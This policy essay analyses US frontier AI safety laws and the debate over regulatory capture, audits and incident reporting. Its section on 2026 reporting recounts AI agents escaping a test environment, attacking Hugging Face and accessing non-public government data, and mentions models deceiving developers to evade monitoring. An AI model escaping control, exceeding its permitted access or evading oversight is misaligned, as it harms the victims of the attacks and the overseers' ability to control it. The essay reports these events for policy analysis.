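| Who writes the safety rules | The company | The company | The company | The company, within federal minimum requirements |
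| Outside check | None required | None required, but a new state office oversees developers | An independent audit every year | A yearly audit, and a licensed verifier for the very largest developers |
| Status at the end of 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Applies from January 2027 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | In committee |

No federal bill on frontier safety had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the rules. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Its prospects in the next Congress depend mostly on the White House. Wiblin, who campaigns for strict rules, says in the podcast *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 60 senators might back an AI safety bill.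 Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, which he expects to be very hard.

President Trump has also tried to stop state AI laws. In December 2025 he created a task force to challenge those that were not "minimally burdensome", according to Babwah Brennen (2026) in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

### The case that the laboratories gain

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the entrenchment objection in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed the RAISE Act among the ten worst state AI policies.

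Critics have more evidence now than they did then. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that both men also want outside evaluators inside every frontier company. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for evaluators, and it might even profit from a slowdown. If a rival needs four months to match the leader's best model, a rule that halves everyone's speed would let the leader sell the best product for eight months instead.

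The effect reverses if a rule slows only the leading laboratories, because rivals below the threshold keep their speed and catch up sooner. None of the four measures limits how fast anyone can develop AI, so for now the objection can rest only on the cost of compliance.

That cost falls on very few companies. SB 53 counts only the computing power a developer has used itself, so a start-up that downloads a large model and adapts it normally has no duties. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone. This answers the complaint about start-ups in general, but the bill would still cover a laboratory that has just grown large enough to challenge OpenAI or Anthropic.

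Suppose the yearly federal audit costs $5 million. The table compares two companies that have only just crossed the bill's thresholds, which are measured over three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $17 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI spending per year | $333 million | $3.3 billion |
| Audit cost as a share of revenue | 30% | 0.3% |
| Audit cost as a share of AI spending | 1.5% | 0.15% |

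The cost of compliance is unlikely to stop a company that spends 20 times its revenue on AI, even if it takes a large share of that revenue. Such a company is funded by its investors, and the cost is 1.5% of its budget. The newcomer still pays ten times as much as the established companies in proportion to its spending, which gives them a slight advantage. California's revenue test is easier on newcomers, since a laboratory can spend billions on training and avoid the main duties until it earns $500 million a year. This is also a loophole, because having few paying customers does not make a model safer.

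The thresholds may also go out of date. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a legal definition can be so broad that it burdens fairly harmless models or so narrow that it misses dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a developer reach today's dangerous capabilities with a third of the computing power, a model that needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would need 5 × 10²⁵. The law would no longer cover it, and only Congress could change that. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, though it can only advise the legislature.

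### What the companies lobbied for

Most of the largest companies opposed SB 1047, the most expensive of the Californian proposals, which is evidence against the claim that they want expensive rules to keep rivals out. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and that Washington should handle the matter. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting some of them, told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, supported it.

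The companies were friendlier to SB 53, which was cheaper to comply with than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to count companies as compliant if they already followed federal or European arrangements. In New York, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act. This record suggests that the companies wanted light rules more than high barriers to entry. Anthropic is the exception, though its support for SB 1047 was lukewarm.

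OpenAI's position in 2026 raises a different suspicion, that the company accepts a modest federal law in order to prevent stricter state laws. That would be a form of regulatory capture even if no rival suffered. The blueprint that OpenAI published on 2 June proposed writing the three states' laws into federal law and then barring the states from regulating the same subject (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The congressional draft that appeared at about the same time also followed the state laws closely (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

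The FRONTIER Act takes a narrower approach. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would displace state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, such as the three laws in the table, but not state rules on how people use AI. It is also stricter than the laws it would replace. The drawback would come later, because the bill would block even stricter rules that California is considering.

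No study has measured whether the state laws reduced competition. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there are too few frontier developers for a statistical test. Investment figures are only weak evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors did not abandon the state after SB 53. The large share linked to two companies is a poor argument against a law that requires them to publish documents, because the cost of computing power favours rich companies far more than publishing documents does.

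### Too few auditors

Audits could entrench the largest companies in another way if few people are qualified to carry them out. Wiblin, who supports California's plans to require evaluators, admits there aren't yet enough qualified ones to examine every laboratory in depth. During a shortage, a company with a long-standing contract would keep its auditor while a newcomer waited or paid more.

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of outside check. Each large developer must have a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. The auditor needs experience with experts in frontier safety but does not need a licence. A very large developer must also hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge at least every six months whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

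The bill's drafters seem to have expected a shortage of verifiers. The duty to hire one starts a year after the department first licenses an organisation with room for a client. If no organisation qualifies, the duty never starts. If one qualifies and has room for a single client, the year begins for every very large developer, and those left without a verifier could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill lets verifiers hire specialists as subcontractors, which would ease the shortage. It also requires the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on the market.

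This shortage would affect the biggest companies first, since only they need a licensed verifier. The ordinary audit is the greater risk for newcomers, because a laboratory that crosses the threshold after the law's first year has 90 days to hire an auditor and would compete with its richest rivals for the same few experts.

Verifiers must also show that they are independent of the AI industry, which shrinks the pool further because most people who understand frontier models work in the industry or soon will. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report on how to carry out SB 53, illustrates the problem. Since finishing work on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI and a third has joined the Californian office that receives the incident reports.

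The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The bill forbids the two to hold a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result, but it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one. The rules for verifiers are better. Verifiers must send each report to the government and the company at the same time, and they can lose their licence if a model they approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless they had warned of the fault.

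An alternative scheme would carry a greater risk of entrenching the largest laboratories. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that developers could choose to have a government-authorised private body certify them, and in return get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A company that could not get an appointment with a certifier would still be exposed to lawsuits from which its larger, certified rivals were protected.

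### Rules as a commitment

Companies can have an honest reason to want a rule that costs them money. In an invented example, two rival laboratories must each decide whether to spend an extra month testing a model. Each earns $8 billion if both test and $6 billion if neither does, because accidents frighten customers. If only one tests, it earns $3 billion and its rival earns $10 billion. Each earns more by skipping the test, whatever the other does, so both skip it and earn $6 billion. A rule requiring both to test raises their earnings to $8 billion each without driving anyone out of the market.

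The computer scientists Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari found a related effect between business partners in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In their mathematical model, a regulator first sets a minimum safety standard. A developer then builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as reading medical scans. The two companies share the revenue on terms they bargained over in advance. A suitable standard that binds both companies can make the product safer and leave them both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

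A weak standard that binds only the specialist can make the product less safe than no standard. The invented figures below show one way this can happen.

| Rule | Safety work by the developer | Safety work by the specialist | Safety of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| The specialist's product must reach 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Both must contribute to a product that reaches 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

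Without a rule, the developer does a fair amount of safety work because an unsafe product would sell badly. Once the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 7, the developer can do less and leave the specialist to make up the difference, so the product is legal but less safe than it was without the rule.

In the model, regulating only the applications of AI is safe if the standard is strong, and risky if it is weak. This risk is a reason for caution about laws such as New York City's, which requires employers to audit hiring software but places no such duty on vendors. It also counts against regulating applications instead of frontier development, an approach that many sceptics of frontier laws prefer. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, considers domestic regulation of how people apply AI broadly feasible, and regulation of frontier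 development much harder.

The model is not based on data. It assumes that companies know the rule and fear the penalty, which was not true of New York's employers. It also describes a developer and its business partner, so it explains support for a standard across the supply chain better than it explains why Anthropic wants a standard that binds OpenAI. The first example, which involves rival laboratories, is closer to that case.

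The four measures give some support to the idea of commitment, because they all concentrate their duties on large developers. That would suit a laboratory that feared its strongest competitors, but one that wanted to keep small companies out would want the law to cover them too. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the company's spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it wanted strong safety standards "for the entire industry", which also fits. But a company can only commit itself by accepting a rule it can't easily change, and SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

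### Companies that write their own rules

The complaint that these laws are futile rests mainly on developers' freedom to rewrite their own frameworks. SB 53 sets no standards for what a framework must achieve, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The attorney general can punish a company for breaking its own rules or lying about them, but not for having poor ones. A company that promises to hold back any model that helps more than 20% of novices through a dangerous laboratory procedure therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "evaluate dangerous capabilities carefully", because the vaguer promise is almost impossible to break.

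The major developers had published such frameworks before the law required them, as the legislature noted. SB 53 added a penalty for ignoring them and a duty on companies that had published less. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi, like Casper and colleagues, values such a law for the evidence it produces, so this case for it depends on whether it produces any.

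The FRONTIER Act would go beyond self-written rules by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and the verifiers judge whether the safeguards work. The verifiers' test is weaker than it sounds, because the bill counts safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a developer expects $100 billion in benefits from its model and the verifier sees a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion. The model would pass, though few people would accept those odds from a nuclear power station.

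The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend a model's development or use for 45 days if he found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, or for a renewable 90 days after a fuller finding. The developer could challenge the order, and the government would have to justify it.

### What reporting added in 2026

The first real test of these duties came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The table compares the events with the deadlines that would have run from OpenAI's discovery of them. The events are taken from OpenAI's technical report on the attack and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,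 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 23 July | Deadline for a report under the FRONTIER Act, had it been law |
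| 4 August | Deadline for a report under SB 53, if the incident qualified |

OpenAI went public within a day, well ahead of either deadline, so a reporting duty would not have informed anyone sooner. The victim had already disclosed the attack. The longest delay was before OpenAI discovered the attack, a week after it ended, and a deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that delay. Carmakers' crash-reporting deadlines have the same weakness. Better monitoring would have helped more, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping.

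SB 53 may not have required a report of the attack. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgement first. The FRONTIER Act does not require injury, so it would almost certainly have covered the attack. But the reports would be confidential, and the public would get only anonymised totals once a year.

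The Australian case is more troubling for the existing laws. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes a breach of a government health portal that came to light only later. OpenAI has not said whether it reported this to the EU's AI Office, and it did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The institute attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents European law covers. A prompt report of the Australian incident in June would have given a regulator several weeks' warning that OpenAI's agents could reach other people's systems, though the regulator might not have acted on it.

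The number of incidents is the best evidence that SB 53's definition of loss of control is too narrow. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI counted these cases itself, and most were probably far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But if none of them injured anyone, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report them as losses of control.

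Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Accounts of the case mention no claim under SB 53. The suit supports Dickinson's view that existing law can deal with new technology, although the court has not yet ruled. Bonta requests a penalty of $2,500 per violation for unfair competition. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI $200,000, a trivial sum for the company, so the court orders he seeks to change its testing matter much more.

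Companies may have reported incidents under the reporting duty that outsiders know nothing about. The law keeps reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services secret, and the first yearly summary is not due until 1 January 2027. The public's information in 2026 came instead from a victim, OpenAI's own announcements and a lawsuit.

California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt someone, and cutting most reporting deadlines from 15 days to two. State-licensed evaluators would examine each large developer, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. Legislators return in December to consider the proposals, but a law they pass in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028.

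### If development moves abroad

The other form of the futility objection is that national rules cannot control a worldwide technology. Proponents argue that if American laboratories slow down or leave, Chinese ones will build the same models, so the danger will be just as great and the United States will lose its lead. Koonin's doubts about regulating frontier development rest on constraints of this kind.

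The legal scholar Gilad Abiri replies to this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which countries drop their safeguards for fear that rivals will get ahead. He argues that any lead they gain will not last, since the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that dropping safeguards makes every country less secure, because weakly protected models help propagandists at first, then people who want biological weapons, and may eventually escape control. Countries that race would also be exposed to each other's accidents.

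A short lead is a weaker argument for regulation than Abiri suggests. If the United States is only two months ahead, a rule that delays its laboratories by three months gives China the lead. He has to show that being slightly ahead is worth little, which depends on what the leader could do with the advantage. A lead of a few weeks would be worth a great deal if it let one country disable the other's defences. His claim that regulation often attracts investment is also hard to reconcile with findings that venture investment in Europe fell relative to other regions after the GDPR.

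But the state laws don't impose a three-month delay. They require companies that spend billions to publish a framework and report accidents, which takes some staff time, and no laboratory would move its researchers to another continent to avoid that. Moving would not necessarily help either, because the FRONTIER Act would cover any developer that operates in American interstate or foreign commerce, so a company would have to give up American customers to escape it. The argument about foreign competition is stronger against a long emergency suspension, or against a cap California is considering on the computing power companies use for automated AI research. It is also strong when a foreign developer lets anyone download its model, because no American regulator can make people delete their copies.

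SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require large developers to explain how they protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. This requirement should appeal to people who worry most about China. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If he is right, a laboratory that tightens its security to satisfy the law would help preserve the American lead.
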